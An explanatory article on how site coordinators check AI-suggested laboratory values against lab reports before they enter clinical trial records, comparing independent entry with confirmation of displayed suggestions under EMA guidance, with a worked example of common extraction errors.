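# Human confirmation of AI-suggested laboratory values before entry into clinical trial records

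## How a laboratory result enters a trial record

Clinical trials of new medicines collect laboratory results from participants, such as blood counts, liver enzymes and cholesterol. Doctors use these results to decide whether someone may join the trial and to watch for harm from the treatment. In a trial of a cholesterol drug, the results also show whether the drug works. Each result has to get from the laboratory into the database that the trial's statisticians analyse, and for many results the last step has been typing by hand from a printed report. Some trial software now uses AI to read the report and suggest a value for each field of the trial's form. A person then has to check each suggestion before it becomes trial data, but there is no agreement on how to do this.

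In a hypothetical cancer trial, a participant gives blood at a hospital visit. The hospital's laboratory measures total bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver is not working properly, and reports 1.4 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), slightly above the reference range of 0.2 to 1.2.

### Who handles the value

The sponsor, often a drug company, is responsible for starting and managing the trial and arranging its funding. The investigator is responsible for the trial at one hospital or clinic, called the site. Both definitions come from the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of a standard that drug regulators in many countries share.

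The bilirubin report goes first to the investigator, who decides whether the high value is clinically significant and, if it is, whether it comes from the participant's existing disease or counts as an adverse event. The investigator records this judgement on the paper report itself, according to the Society for Clinical Data Management's *Laboratory Data Handling* (2023), a practice chapter that first appeared in 2009. That report is the source document, the record in which the observation first appears. (The phrase is ageing. ACRP's *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025), from an association of clinical research staff, lists "source records" as the current term.)

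The site coordinator, who enters trial data on the investigator's behalf, then opens the electronic case report form (eCRF), which collects the data the protocol requires for each participant. The coordinator finds the field for total bilirubin at this visit and types 1.4. The electronic data capture (EDC) system, which the sponsor usually supplies, stores the forms and their history. *Data Flow Construction and Quality Evaluation of Electronic Source Data in Clinical Trials* (Yuan, Mei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes this routine at a Beijing cancer hospital, where the laboratory's computer held the results and a coordinator copied them by hand into the sponsor's system.

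Procedures vary by site. In the Tanzanian trial reported in *Safety, Tolerability, and Immunogenicity of the TANCoV-1.3.20 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine Among Healthy Participants*, the laboratory manager signs the results and a clinician enters them after review. The investigator may delegate data entry to anyone qualified, but remains ultimately responsible.

Once the value is in, the EDC system runs automatic rules on it, known as edit checks. *Laboratory Data Handling* gives one that fits the example: if total bilirubin exceeds 1.0 mg/dL, the form should also contain a direct bilirubin value. Rules like this are good at catching missing or implausible values. If the coordinator had typed 14, a range rule would probably have flagged it. But if the coordinator had typed 1.2, after reading the upper limit of the range from the next column, the value would have looked normal and the participant's raised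 bilirubin would not have been recorded in the database. Only someone who compares the form with the report can see that error.

The last person in the chain is the monitor, who usually works for the sponsor and takes no part in the clinical conduct of the trial at the site. The monitor later compares the entered data with source documents, and the site corrects any discrepancies the monitor finds. The sponsor should not change the site's data unless the change is justified and documented and the investigator has agreed to it in advance.

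### Central and local laboratories

Many laboratory results don't need to be typed in, because a central laboratory sends them to the sponsor as electronic files. The laboratory analyses samples from many sites using the same equipment and reference ranges. Before the trial begins, the laboratory and sponsor complete a data transfer agreement that sets the file format, the test names, the frequency of delivery and which results must stay hidden because they could reveal who is on which treatment. The sponsor checks a test file against the agreement. Software then reconciles every delivery with the trial database on details such as participant number, visit and date of birth. According to *Laboratory Data Handling*, the most common errors on this route are in demographic details, where somebody filled in the form accompanying the sample incorrectly and the file no longer matches the database.

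A local laboratory is close to the site, often in the same hospital, and trials use it when they need results quickly. In oncology, the result may decide whether the participant gets a dose. Local laboratories typically cannot send files to the sponsor, so the site enters the results. Each laboratory also has its own reference ranges, and often its own units. The chapter calls the entry work time-consuming and error-prone. Its examples are dates entered in American order where the form expects European order, a specific gravity of 1.014 entered as 1014, and a result in one unit beside a reference range in another. The chapter reflects practitioners' experience in 2009 and gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often each error happens.

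Yuan and colleagues counted 2,708 blood biochemistry tests for six participants in a lung cancer trial, or about 450 each. IQVIA, which sells local laboratory data management, estimates that a late-phase study might use more than 500 local laboratories. Even a fraction of this vendor's figure would mean many report layouts.

The two kinds of laboratory have become less distinct since 2009, because some hospitals now send local results straight from their own systems. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York lets approved sponsors pull data on demand, according to its *Clinical Trial Direct Data Exchange Program*. SCRS's *Genentech EHR EDC Experience* (2025) reports that the drug company Genentech has worked on similar connections since 2019 and has tested one for local laboratory data with an American medical centre. Applied Clinical Trials' *eSource Interoperability Between EHR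 and EDC* describes a London pilot that moved 6,664 data points for four participants, including laboratory results, from the hospital record into a copy of the study database. One trial may use both manual transcription and direct transfer. Under the protocol of *TB-PRACTECAL*, a tuberculosis trial, staff write laboratory data on forms and then transcribe them, unless the laboratory has a computer system that meets the American rules on electronic records, in which case the data go directly to the trial database.

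In the Beijing project, direct transfer did not fill every field. Yuan and colleagues transferred 12,968 of the 13,540 blood biochemistry values needed for the trial, but only 15 of 40 urine values, because during the pandemic some participants had their tests done elsewhere and brought the results back on paper. Some fields could not be transferred at all, because the laboratory system had no entry for "not done" and an investigator has to judge clinical significance.

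AI suggestions matter mostly for results that a direct connection doesn't carry, and for the many sites that have no such connection. A central laboratory's file already labels each number with its test, unit and participant, so nothing has to be read off a page. A wrong mapping in a file transfer tends to repeat in every file, so testing has a fair chance of finding it, whereas a misread digit on a poor scan may affect only one result for one participant.

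### From the page to a suggestion

An extraction tool is software that turns a page into proposed field values. The EDC vendor Castor describes one sequence of steps for this on its product page, *Upload the source. Skip manual data entry*. Castor is describing its own tool, but the main steps follow from the task, so any tool has to handle them somehow.

The tool first receives the document as a PDF, scan or photograph. In Castor's version, the software then draws redaction boxes over names, record numbers and dates of birth, and only the redacted copy is sent for extraction. This protects the participant's privacy, but the extraction step cannot use the name to detect that someone has uploaded the wrong person's report, so a person has to catch that mistake. *Laboratory Data Handling* calls for extra attention to participant identifiers in local laboratory data even when no AI is used.

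The tool then recognises the text and the layout. A PDF from the laboratory's computer usually contains the characters, but a scan is only a picture, so the tool has to distinguish a 1 from a 7. Layout is harder because a laboratory report is a table with columns for the test, result, unit and reference range, and sometimes the previous visit's result. The tool has to establish that 1.4 belongs to the row "total bilirubin" and is the current visit's result.

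The software then matches the row of the lab report to a field on the trial form. The report may say "T. Bili" where the form says "Bilirubin, total", and the next row may be direct bilirubin, a different test with a nearly identical name. Castor maps values to CDASH, a published standard for trial form fields, or to a scheme built for the study.

If the form needs it, the tool next converts what it has read. It may have to rewrite a date, or multiply 1.4 mg/dL by 17.1 to get about 24 micromoles per litre. Some forms avoid this by taking the result and unit as printed and leaving conversion to the sponsor, who can use a single table of factors for every laboratory. This also makes checking easier, because the person checking only has to see that two numbers match, rather than redo the calculation or trust it.

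Finally, the tool displays the suggestion, a value it has read from the source document and proposes for the field but that no one has yet accepted. The suggestion often comes with a confidence score, which is the tool's estimate of how likely the value is to be right. (Castor notes that the percentages on its page are illustrative.) Many tools could also mark the passage they used, and Castor's draws a box around it on the PDF. The box saves the reviewer from searching for the passage, but it can also mislead. If the tool has picked the direct bilirubin row by mistake, the suggestion will match the number in the box, and only a reviewer who also checks the row's label will see the error.

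Where an AI suggestion appears on the screen matters for regulatory compliance. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) allows sites to transcribe paper source data by hand or with "a validated entry tool". It also directs designers not to prepopulate or automatically fill data fields, except with uneditable values that the system derives from data already entered. A suggestion that is already in the field when the coordinator opens the form comes close to what that rule forbids. Showing the suggestion beside an empty field, and entering it only when the coordinator acts, seems easier to defend.

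### Confirmation, source data verification and sign-off

"Human review" can mean any of three separate checks, which differ in who does them, when, and how closely anyone looks at an individual value.

Confirmation happens before the value enters the record. A named person compares the suggestion with the source document and then accepts, corrects or rejects it. For the bilirubin result, this means finding the right participant's report from the right date, then reading the number in the right row with its unit. The site coordinator is the natural choice because they would otherwise have typed the value, but Castor gives the work to its own medically trained staff.

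The monitor verifies source data afterwards. The European Medicines Agency's good clinical practice guideline asks monitors to verify that the data ranked as more critical in the monitoring plan agree with the source, and it lets them check reported data by sampling. Whether a monitor checks this 1.4 therefore depends on the plan. Bilirubin would probably rank high in a trial of a drug with suspected liver toxicity, but it might not in another trial. *Laboratory Data Handling* expects the monitor to catch transcription errors from local reports, but a monitor who checks only samples can't be relied on to catch an error in any one value.

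At investigator sign-off, the investigator or an authorised member of staff signs to endorse the data that the site has submitted to the sponsor. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline on computerised systems, the signature is documented confirmation that the data are, among other things, accurate and complete. The guideline calls for signatures at set points during the trial and states that a single one just before the database closes will rarely be enough. But one signature can still cover hundreds of values, and it does not show that anyone compared the report with the form. Sign-off is also separate from the investigator's earlier note on the paper report, which is written before data entry and concerns the participant's health.

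For many local results, confirmation may be the only time a person compares the suggested value with the lab report. A careless confirmation is more serious than it appears, because people who handle the data later may reasonably assume that someone has already checked the value.

The main threat to human confirmation is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough, or to miss what the automation missed. A coordinator can show this bias by accepting a suggested value of 1.2 because the last fifty suggestions were right, or by failing to notice that the tool skipped the direct bilirubin row.

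There are three main views on how confirmation should work. In the first, the coordinator enters the value from the report before seeing the AI's suggestion, and software compares the two. In the second, a person sees every suggestion alongside the report and confirms it. In the third, people review only the values most likely to be wrong or most important to the trial, and validation of the process covers the rest. Supporters of these views disagree about how often people and tools make mistakes, whether reviewers notice wrong suggestions, and what record would show that someone really checked a value.

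## Entering the value before seeing the suggestion

The argument for independent entry, the first of the three views, is that a suggested value can't influence a coordinator who hasn't seen it. If the tool has mistakenly taken 0.4 from the direct bilirubin row, the coordinator still has to find total bilirubin on the report and read its value.

Independent entry also narrows the search for errors. If the coordinator types 1.4 and the tool has read 0.4, at least one of them is wrong, and the software can flag the field. A coordinator who confirms forty displayed suggestions gets no such flag and has to check all forty with equal care.

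### The procedure

The coordinator opens the report, checks that it belongs to the right participant and visit, and finds the row. The field on the eCRF is empty. The coordinator types 1.4, selects mg/dL and saves the entry. The software fetches the suggestion only after the entry is saved, then compares the two. If they match, the coordinator goes on to the next field. If they differ, the coordinator returns to the report, decides what it shows, and records whether the typed value was right, the suggestion was right, or neither was. It is worth taking a few extra seconds to add a short reason, such as "tool read the direct bilirubin row", because a vendor can't act on a correction alone.

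When the software compares the coordinator's entry with the AI's suggestion, it has to treat 1.4 and 1.40 as the same number, or it will give the coordinator too many false alarms. It also has to compare units, because 1.4 mg/dL and 1.4 micromoles per litre are very different results. If only the coordinator or only the AI found a result, the software should count that as a mismatch. Otherwise, a row that the coordinator overlooked will pass unnoticed.

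This method is also weak when the two values disagree. Once the software shows both, the coordinator's judgment is no longer independent, and a coordinator who correctly typed 1.4 may change it to a suggested 1.2. A more careful design would first report only that the values differ, ask for a second reading, and then show the suggestion. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) similarly holds that edit checks should not cause bias, and it expects sponsors to be able to trace any change someone makes in response to one. Mismatches could also go to a second person, which costs more but removes the temptation to defend one's own typing.

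Nearly all the work this method adds is typing, because the coordinator should rarely need to check the report a second time. Suppose, for illustration, that the coordinator gets 4 values in 1,000 wrong and the tool gets 10 in 1,000 wrong. They would then disagree on about 14 values in 1,000. For a participant with 450 blood chemistry results, as in the Beijing trial, the coordinator would need to recheck about six values.

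### What double data entry shows

Independent entry comes from double data entry, in which two clerks type the same paper form separately, software compares their versions, and a third person settles the differences. It keeps the comparison but replaces the second clerk with the AI tool. Studies of double data entry therefore provide some evidence about how well comparison works, but not about how an AI tool performs as one of the two readers.

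*Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* (Shaffer, Doumbia and colleagues, 2018) describes large-scale double entry in a malaria study that followed residents of four communities in Mali, Senegal and The Gambia. The study was not a drug trial. Staff filled in paper forms in the field and took them to data centres, where two clerks entered each form without seeing each other's work. The software listed the disagreements, and a supervisor checked the original form to choose the correct answer.

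The comparison revealed 46,190 errors in about 5.5 million fields, or 0.84%. The rate ranged from 0.015% in Gambissara in The Gambia to 2.12% in Dioro in Mali, and 27% of participants had at least one error in their records. After the supervisors made corrections, the reported error rate was 0% at every site.

The final figure of 0% follows from how the study counted errors. It counted an error wherever the two clerks' entries disagreed, so once a supervisor had settled every disagreement, the count had to be zero, even if both clerks had misread a digit in the same way. The researchers also compared a random 3 to 5% of forms with the database, which could catch such errors, but the 0% comes only from comparing the clerks' entries.

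If the two clerks were equally accurate and their mistakes were unrelated, a disagreement rate of 0.84% would mean that each got about 0.42% of fields wrong. Both would then be wrong on the same field about 18 times in a million, or in fewer than 100 of the 5.5 million fields. Even then they would usually have typed different wrong values, and the software would have caught them. Double entry is therefore close to perfect for random slips of the finger or eye, but only if the clerks' mistakes are unrelated.

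*Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977* (Khan, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this assumption can fail badly. The team worked from a 553-page scan of handwritten records, which they judged unsuitable for automatic text extraction. Five people first transcribed the 3,255 cases. The team checked a random sample of 327 cases against the scan, found 51 errors and reported an error rate of 1.60%. Two other people then transcribed everything again, a script compared the two versions, and the team returned to the scan for each mismatch. When they checked a new sample of 651 cases against the scan, the error rate was 1.01%.

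This is a better test than the West African one because the researchers measured the final error rate against the source, not against another transcription. The result is also much less impressive. If each round had an error rate of 1.6% and the mistakes were unrelated, only about 0.03% of fields should have been wrong in both, but the team found more than thirty times that. Some of the remaining errors may come from mismatches that someone resolved wrongly, and the before and after figures come from different samples, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. But the pattern across fields suggests that the document itself caused errors. The error rate was 0.15% for sex, 0.46% for age, and 2.92% for national outbreak numbers, which the scanner had often cut off at the edge of the page. When part of a number is missing, two people tend to guess the same digits, so comparing their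 entries may not reveal the error.

This is the most serious objection to independent entry, and it applies directly to laboratory reports. If a poor fax makes 1.4 look like 1.1, the coordinator and the tool may both read it as 1.1, and the software will record a match. Agreement also doesn't show that the report was the right one. If someone has uploaded the previous month's results, the coordinator and the tool can both read them correctly and agree on values from the wrong month.

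Supporters of independent entry have some good replies. Most laboratory reports are printed, and a PDF straight from a laboratory's computer has no smudges, so shared misreadings should be much rarer than in handwriting from 1977. A coordinator who can't read a value can also ask the laboratory for a clean copy, whereas Khan and colleagues could only leave the cell blank. The software could require a second look whenever the tool's confidence score is low, even if the two values match. It could also have the coordinator type the collection date from the report and compare that too, which would catch some reports uploaded for the wrong visit.

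The objection also doesn't favour showing the suggestion first, because a coordinator who sees 1.1 on the screen next to a smudged digit is, if anything, more likely to read the smudge as 1.1. The Somali study undermines the claim that a match proves a value correct, but not the case for typing the value first.

### Does a suggestion count as prepopulation?

European rules give independent entry a further advantage, although its size depends on how one reads them. Section 4.7 of the European Medicines Agency's 2023 guideline on computerised systems contains a rule against fields that are "prepopulated or automatically filled in". It exempts derived values that cannot be edited, such as body surface area, which software can calculate from height and weight.

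Under Section 6.1.1, staff may transcribe paper data by hand or with a validated entry tool. For manual transcription, the agency expects methods proportionate to the risk to ensure quality, such as double data entry. Independent entry fits both sections, since a person types the value into an empty field and the AI tool provides the second entry.

It is less clear whether the rule covers a suggestion that appears beside an empty field. The guideline's glossary defines neither "prepopulated" nor "automatically filled in", but on the plain meaning of the words, an empty field is not prepopulated, whatever appears next to it. A coordinator in a hurry could still copy the suggested number without opening the report, and the rule is presumably meant to keep values out of the record when nobody has read or observed them. But extending the rule to prevent this would go far beyond its wording. The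 same reasoning would also stop a form from displaying the participant's result from the previous visit.

The strict reading of section 4.7 has more support when a suggestion fills the field after the coordinator clicks "accept", because the software does write the value. But the agency can't have meant that software may never write to an editable field, since the same guideline recognises that an eCRF may contain data transferred from other systems, and a validated entry tool has to put its output somewhere. The section more naturally covers values that appear without anyone having acted on them. If so, clicking to accept a single value that the coordinator has just checked would be acceptable. A button that accepts forty suggestions at once would be much harder to defend, because a single click would replace the separate check of each value.

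This remains an interpretation, and an inspector could take the stricter view. Accepting a suggestion with a click means the sponsor can no longer describe the process simply as transcription by hand, so it would probably have to show that the tool is validated. In a notice to sponsors, EMA stresses the qualification and validation of systems that manage trial data, citing recent inspection findings. With independent entry, the tool still needs testing, but a person has typed every value in the record, and a bad tool mostly produces extra mismatches.

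### What the rules leave open about AI

The guideline doesn't settle the matter for AI. It gives several examples of AI uses in trials, including finding participants, deciding eligibility and coding adverse events, but reading values from laboratory reports isn't among them. It applies to AI only the expectations that hold for all computer systems, and the European Medicines Agency left further requirements to a possible future annex.

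That annex does not seem to have appeared. The inspectors responsible for the guideline did not list an annex among the guideline activities in EMA's *3-year work plan for the GCP IWG* (2023), which runs to the end of 2026. According to EMA's *Annual Report of the Good Clinical Practice Inspectors Working Group 2024* (2026), they discussed AI at a workshop in Cyprus in October 2024. The only published question-and-answer they updated that year was about sending revised investigator's brochures and consent forms to sites. They have also added a question-and-answer on "productivity applications", but *Can Productivity Applications be Used in Clinical Trials?* explains that these are general programs for documents, spreadsheets and the like.

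The most recent evidence is EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report*, published in May 2026. Its table of AI guidance for each stage of a medicine's life has a dash for clinical development and trials. According to a note beside it, guidance on AI in clinical development is planned for 2026 to 2028. Some general documents cover every stage, including a set of principles that EMA and the American regulator, the FDA, agreed in 2025.

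Sponsors may mistake a different AI annex for the missing one. *Annex 22*, a draft from PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, covers AI models in critical applications and has sections on test data and confidence, but it applies to the manufacture of medicines. European manufacturing inspectors plan to finish their text by the end of 2026, according to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*. A sponsor could use ideas from the PIC/S draft to test an extraction tool, but not to resolve the question about prepopulated fields.

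### Lost time and ways round the method

The practical complaint about independent entry is that it defeats most of the tool's purpose. Sites want AI suggestions so that coordinators can stop typing, but with independent entry coordinators type as much as before and also have to resolve mismatches.

Entering the value before seeing the suggestion gives up much of the time the suggestion could save, but the loss is smaller than it first appears. Typing "1.4" takes a second or two. Most of the work is opening the right report, finding the right row, and reading the number and its unit, and a coordinator who properly confirms a displayed suggestion must do the same. If confirmation is several times faster than typing, the coordinator may be skipping some of these steps, though some of the difference may be legitimate because a highlighted passage saves searching. Coordinators entering values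 independently have to work without the highlight because it may be on the wrong row.

The comparison also depends on how a site enters values now. A site that already pays two people to enter each value would need only one. A site where one coordinator types each value once, as is usual for local laboratory results, would save no work at entry, and the benefit would be greater accuracy. That might save some work later, because each error a monitor finds sends the coordinator back to the same report weeks afterwards. European inspectors still list discrepancies between source data and the eCRF among their common findings, but EMA reports that only 9 of 335 major and critical findings in 2024 fell in the category for reporting in the case report form or diary, which also includes late and missing entries.

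A sponsor could also limit the method to the results that matter most. In a trial of a drug that may damage the liver, coordinators might type the bilirubin and liver enzyme values before seeing the suggestions, and confirm displayed suggestions for everything else. This seems consistent with the European guideline, under which measures should be in proportion to risk. However, coordinators would have to switch between two ways of working on one page, and some would find that irritating.

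Irritated coordinators look for shortcuts. If the tool runs in a separate window or produces a marked-up copy of the report, the coordinator can read the suggestion there and type it in. The record will then show two independent readings that agree, when there was only one. This is worse than displaying the suggestion openly, because anyone who reviews the data later will trust the match more than they should. Even when the suggestion is properly hidden, a coordinator can type any number, wait for the mismatch, and then take the tool's value.

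Software can make it difficult to get around this step by holding the suggestion on the server until the coordinator has saved an entry, and by keeping that first entry in the audit trail if the coordinator changes it. A coordinator who types nonsense to reveal suggestions would leave a long run of first entries that all change to the tool's value within seconds. Copying the tool's value from another window is harder to detect, but it can be noticed when the tool is wrong. A shared mistake on a smudged report may be innocent, because a coordinator could easily misread the same smudge. But if a coordinator's first entries keep repeating tool errors that a person would have no reason to make, such as wrongly taking values from the direct bilirubin row of a clear report, copying is the most likely explanation.

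## Checking every displayed suggestion against the laboratory report

Confirming displayed suggestions takes a site less work than independent entry. Nobody has to type the values, and a tool can remove most of the searching by opening a long scan at the right page and marking the row. If it also converts the unit, the coordinator can spend the time saved comparing the suggestion with the report.

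Accepting a suggestion with a click also prevents typing errors. The coordinator can't mistype 1.4 as 14 or enter the potassium value in the sodium field, so most of the remaining errors are the tool's, which the coordinator's check is meant to find.

EMA's good clinical practice guideline requires the investigator to ensure that the data the site reports are accurate, complete, legible and timely, and that any differences from the source records are explained. If a person confirms every value, the investigator can point to someone who looked at each field, which isn't possible with selective review. A person reading the whole report may also notice something no rule covers, such as a handwritten note that the participant had not fasted.

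Supporters can also fairly cite the guideline's advice against unnecessary transcription between the source record and the trial's form. But this advice better supports direct transfer, because an extraction tool still transcribes the value.

All of this assumes that the coordinator compares each suggestion with the laboratory report. The confirming click is the same whether the coordinator checked the value properly or only glanced at a plausible number.

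### Two products built on confirmation

According to Castor's page about site uploads, the company's medically trained staff confirm the values extracted by Castor Catalyst, the tool described earlier, and nothing enters the EDC system until someone has approved it. *Source in. Clean data out*, Castor's overview of the same product, says that either the customer's own team approves each value or Castor's staff do so as a paid service.

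Letting a vendor's staff confirm values for a site raises a practical problem as well as a question of responsibility. A reviewer at a software company can't look up the participant's hospital number or walk down to the laboratory, as a site coordinator can, and may not see the participant's name. Castor doesn't state whether its reviewers work from the original document or the redacted copy. If they use the redacted copy, someone at the site has to check that the report belongs to the right person.

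Castor reports figures from one live, paper-based study in which people reviewed every value, and it warns that they are not an average for the product. Reviewers corrected 0.8% of the extractions. This understates the tool's error rate if reviewers missed any mistakes. If they noticed only half, the tool was wrong 1.6% of the time. Castor compares its error rate after review with a 6.6% rate for abstraction by hand, but doesn't explain where that number comes from. It also claims that its audit trail satisfies US rules on electronic records, but this is the company's own assessment.

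Cai (2025), in *Magic Capture*, describes a similar feature in an EDC system made by Harbor, the company Cai writes for. Site coordinators scan and upload their source documents, and the software matches each page to a participant and a form before extracting the values. The coordinators review the results and correct any errors, and the software then fills in the fields and saves them. Sites don't have to redact names before uploading, so a coordinator can compare the name on the page with the participant. That check matters a great deal because if the software assigns a page to the wrong participant, a whole set of correctly read values goes into the wrong record.

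Magic Capture gives each value a confidence score to help coordinators find the ones that may need a second look. Crossed-out handwriting, for example, consistently gets a low score. Coordinators still review every value, including those with high scores.

Harbor tested the feature on four coordinators, who each entered the same 37 pages of data-heavy source documents by hand and with Magic Capture. By hand they took two hours on average, and the fastest took an hour and 25 minutes. With Magic Capture they took 10 to 15 minutes. According to Cai, they were 100% accurate with both methods. Harbor was testing its own product on documents it chose. The coordinators also seem to have done the manual entry first, so they would have already typed every value once before reviewing it.

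The speed raises some doubt about how thorough the check was. Ten to 15 minutes for 37 pages is 16 to 24 seconds a page. If a page held 15 values, the coordinator had one to two seconds for each, which is enough to see that two numbers match but probably not enough to check the row, unit and date as well. Cai's statement that the workflow complies with the American rules on electronic records and with good clinical practice is also a company claim.

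### The comparison, step by step

A suggested number can match a number on the page and still be wrong, so the coordinator has to compare more than the digits. The checks below start with the whole document, because there is no point in checking individual values if the report belongs to someone else. The coordinator makes the first three checks once per report, the next four for every result, and the last one at the end.

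The order is based on reasoning, and so is the most important habit, which is to read the report before the suggestion. The coordinator finds the row, reads "1.4 milligrams per decilitre", and only then looks at the tool's value. This keeps the main idea of independent entry without the typing, but it leaves no record of the first reading. Software could encourage the habit by showing only the report at first and revealing each suggestion when the coordinator clicks on its row.

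Several of the checks are based on rules. Most of these rules specify what an American laboratory must put on its report, so they make a check possible but do not require the coordinator to do it.

1. Participant and report. Compare the name or hospital number on the report with the participant's, and make sure that the form is open under the right participant code. There are rules at both ends. CMS (2025), the American agency that oversees clinical laboratories, requires in its guidance for inspectors that a report carry the patient's name and an identification number, or a unique identifier in place of the name. EMA's guideline requires a participant code that the investigator can trace back to the person. Look at every page, because a scan may contain two people's reports.

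2. Collection date and visit. The date on which someone drew the blood decides which visit the result belongs to. The CMS list of required items includes the date of the report but not the date of collection, and the two can differ. In an example from the guidance, a laboratory finishes a blood count on 14 August and an HIV test from the same order on 15 August, so the results carry different report dates. New York is stricter: Wadsworth Center's *General Systems Standards* (2026), from the state's public health laboratory, lists the collection date as a separate item. There is also some evidence that tools find dates difficult. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a tool extracted laboratory values from clinical documents with over 95% accuracy, but its accuracy on exact dates ranged from 40% to 95%. These were dates of many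 kinds, so the study gives no error rate for collection dates. For some fields, accuracy rose by up to 45 percentage points when the researchers accepted any date within a month. Many of the errors were therefore near misses, and in a trial with frequent visits a near miss can put a result under the wrong one.

3. Preliminary, final or corrected status. CMS requires a laboratory to label a preliminary result clearly and date it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a laboratory that discovers an error in a reported result has to notify whoever ordered the test, issue a corrected report and keep both versions. A participant's file may therefore quite properly contain two complete-looking reports that disagree. The rules supply the labels, and common sense supplies the check: look for the words "preliminary" and "corrected", compare the times of issue, and use the latest version.

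4. Test and specimen. Read the whole label of the row, including the specimen. Creatinine in urine is a different test from creatinine in blood, just as direct bilirubin differs from total bilirubin. CMS requires the specimen source where it is relevant, and its examples include plasma, serum and urine. Reading the label to the end is advice from reasoning.

5. Number, decimal point and sign. Find the column for the current result, then compare every digit, the decimal point and any "less than" or "greater than" sign. Under the CMS guidance, "less than" means that the result is below the smallest amount the laboratory can detect, and "greater than" that it is above the upper limit. The sign is part of the result, so a suggestion that drops it is wrong even if the digits match.

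6. Unit and conversion. If the form takes the unit on the report, the two should match. If the tool has converted the value, repeat the calculation with the sponsor's table of factors. CMS requires units where they apply, but the advice to redo the sum is again reasoning.

7. Reference range and flag. The range should come from this laboratory, suit the participant's age and sex, and use the same unit as the result. CMS requires laboratories to make their ranges available but allows them to do so separately, so a report without ranges isn't necessarily incomplete. The flag for a high or low result is a useful cross-check that costs almost nothing. If the report marks a result as low and the suggested value sits inside the range, somebody or something has misread the row.

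8. Results the tool omitted. Go down the report rather than the form, and look for any result the protocol requires that has no suggestion. Read the comments as well, because both CMS and New York require the laboratory to report problems with a specimen. EMA's guideline demands complete data, but it doesn't prescribe how to find a gap, and starting from the report is simply the most direct way.

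For a report with twenty results, this comes to 84 comparisons. Many take less than a second, and an experienced coordinator will make several at one glance, but 16 to 24 seconds a page is far too little time for all of them.

### A worked report

In this invented example, a participant has blood taken at a trial visit on 3 March. The hospital laboratory issues a report at 11:40, then finds a fault in one analyser, reruns the sample and issues a corrected report at 16:05. The coordinator scans both reports into one file, and the tool proposes these values.

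| Test | On the report | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, serum | 1.10 mg/dL; range 0.70 to 1.20 | 97 µmol/L |
| Potassium, serum | 6.1 mmol/L at 11:40; 4.2 mmol/L at 16:05, marked "corrected" | 6.1 mmol/L |
| Alanine aminotransferase (ALT), a liver enzyme | <5 U/L | 5 U/L |
| Haemoglobin | 9.8 g/dL, flagged low; range 12.0 to 15.5; previous result 12.6 | 12.6 g/dL |
| Platelets | 212 × 10⁹/L, at the top of the last page | None |

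The name, hospital number and collection date are correct on every page, so the coordinator can move on to the report's status and the individual results.

The creatinine suggestion is the only correct one, although it looks the least like the value on the laboratory report. The report gives 1.10 mg/dL, but the form takes micromoles per litre. Multiplying 1.10 by 88.4 gives 97.2, which rounds to the suggested 97. If the tool had used the factor for bilirubin, 17.1, it would have suggested 19. The coordinator also checks that the tool has converted the reference range, to about 62 to 106. If the range were still 0.70 to 1.20, a normal result would appear to be about 80 times the upper limit. The coordinator accepts the suggestion.

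The suggested potassium value of 6.1 passes every check except the one on status. It appears in the file in the potassium row, with the right unit, for the right person on the right day. The coordinator corrects the value to 4.2 and gives the corrected report as the reason. The coordinator should also tell the investigator, because a potassium of 6.1 is high enough for a doctor to act on, and someone may have done so in the hours between the two reports. Both reports stay in the file. If the site had already entered 6.1 at noon, the coordinator would change the entry, and under EMA's guideline the change must be traceable and must not hide the original value.

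The number check catches the ALT error if the coordinator reads the less-than sign as well as the digit. Entering 5 would record a measurement the laboratory never made, because it established only that the level was below 5. The coordinator restores the sign, which some forms put in a separate field. If this form accepts only digits, the coordinator should follow the study's form-completion instructions, or ask the sponsor's data manager if they don't cover the case. The coordinator doesn't need to ask the laboratory, because its report is clear.

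The suggested haemoglobin value, 12.6, comes from the previous-result column. A coordinator who has read the column headings and found 9.8 before looking at the suggestion will see the mismatch at once. The flag also shows the error, because the report marks the result as low and 12.6 is within the range. The coordinator can also compare related tests, as CMS suggests laboratories do. For example, haemoglobin multiplied by three should roughly equal the haematocrit, the percentage of the blood that consists of red cells. If this report gives a haematocrit of 29%, that fits 9.8 but not 12.6, which predicts about 38%. The coordinator corrects the value to 9.8. Accepting the suggestion would have hidden a fall of 2.8 g/dL since the last visit, which might mean that the participant is bleeding.

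The platelet count appears only in the final search for omitted results, and the coordinator types it in by hand.

None of these suggestions calls for outright rejection, because in each case the report contains a value that belongs in the field. The coordinator rejects a suggestion when the report contains no such value. For example, if the tool had suggested a urine glucose for a blood glucose field, and the laboratory had not measured blood glucose, the coordinator would reject the suggestion and record the test as not done. If the last page had belonged to another patient, the coordinator would reject everything the tool took from it, including values that looked plausible.

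The coordinator should contact the laboratory when the report itself is unclear or incomplete. If the second report had carried no time of issue and no "corrected" label, the coordinator could not have known which potassium value to use, and choosing 4.2 because it looks healthier would have been a guess. The same applies to an illegible digit or a missing collection date. As a test, the coordinator should ask if a second careful reader could not settle the question from the same pages.

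### Marking the source passage

Harbor's software, like Castor's, draws a rectangle around the text that a value came from, which saves people a search and helps them understand mistakes. *From archive to resource* (2026) describes how teams working with archived reports at the drug companies Bayer and Roche checked extracted details against the originals. For every item, the software returned the value, the exact text behind it, the page number and the section name. This made checking faster and helped the checkers tell whether the AI had searched the wrong section or misinterpreted the right one.

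The same distinction is useful for laboratory reports. If the rectangle is around the previous haemoglobin result, the tool chose the wrong column, but if it is around the current result and the number beside it is different, the tool misread the digits. As with independent entry, the coordinator should record which error occurred when giving the reason for a correction.

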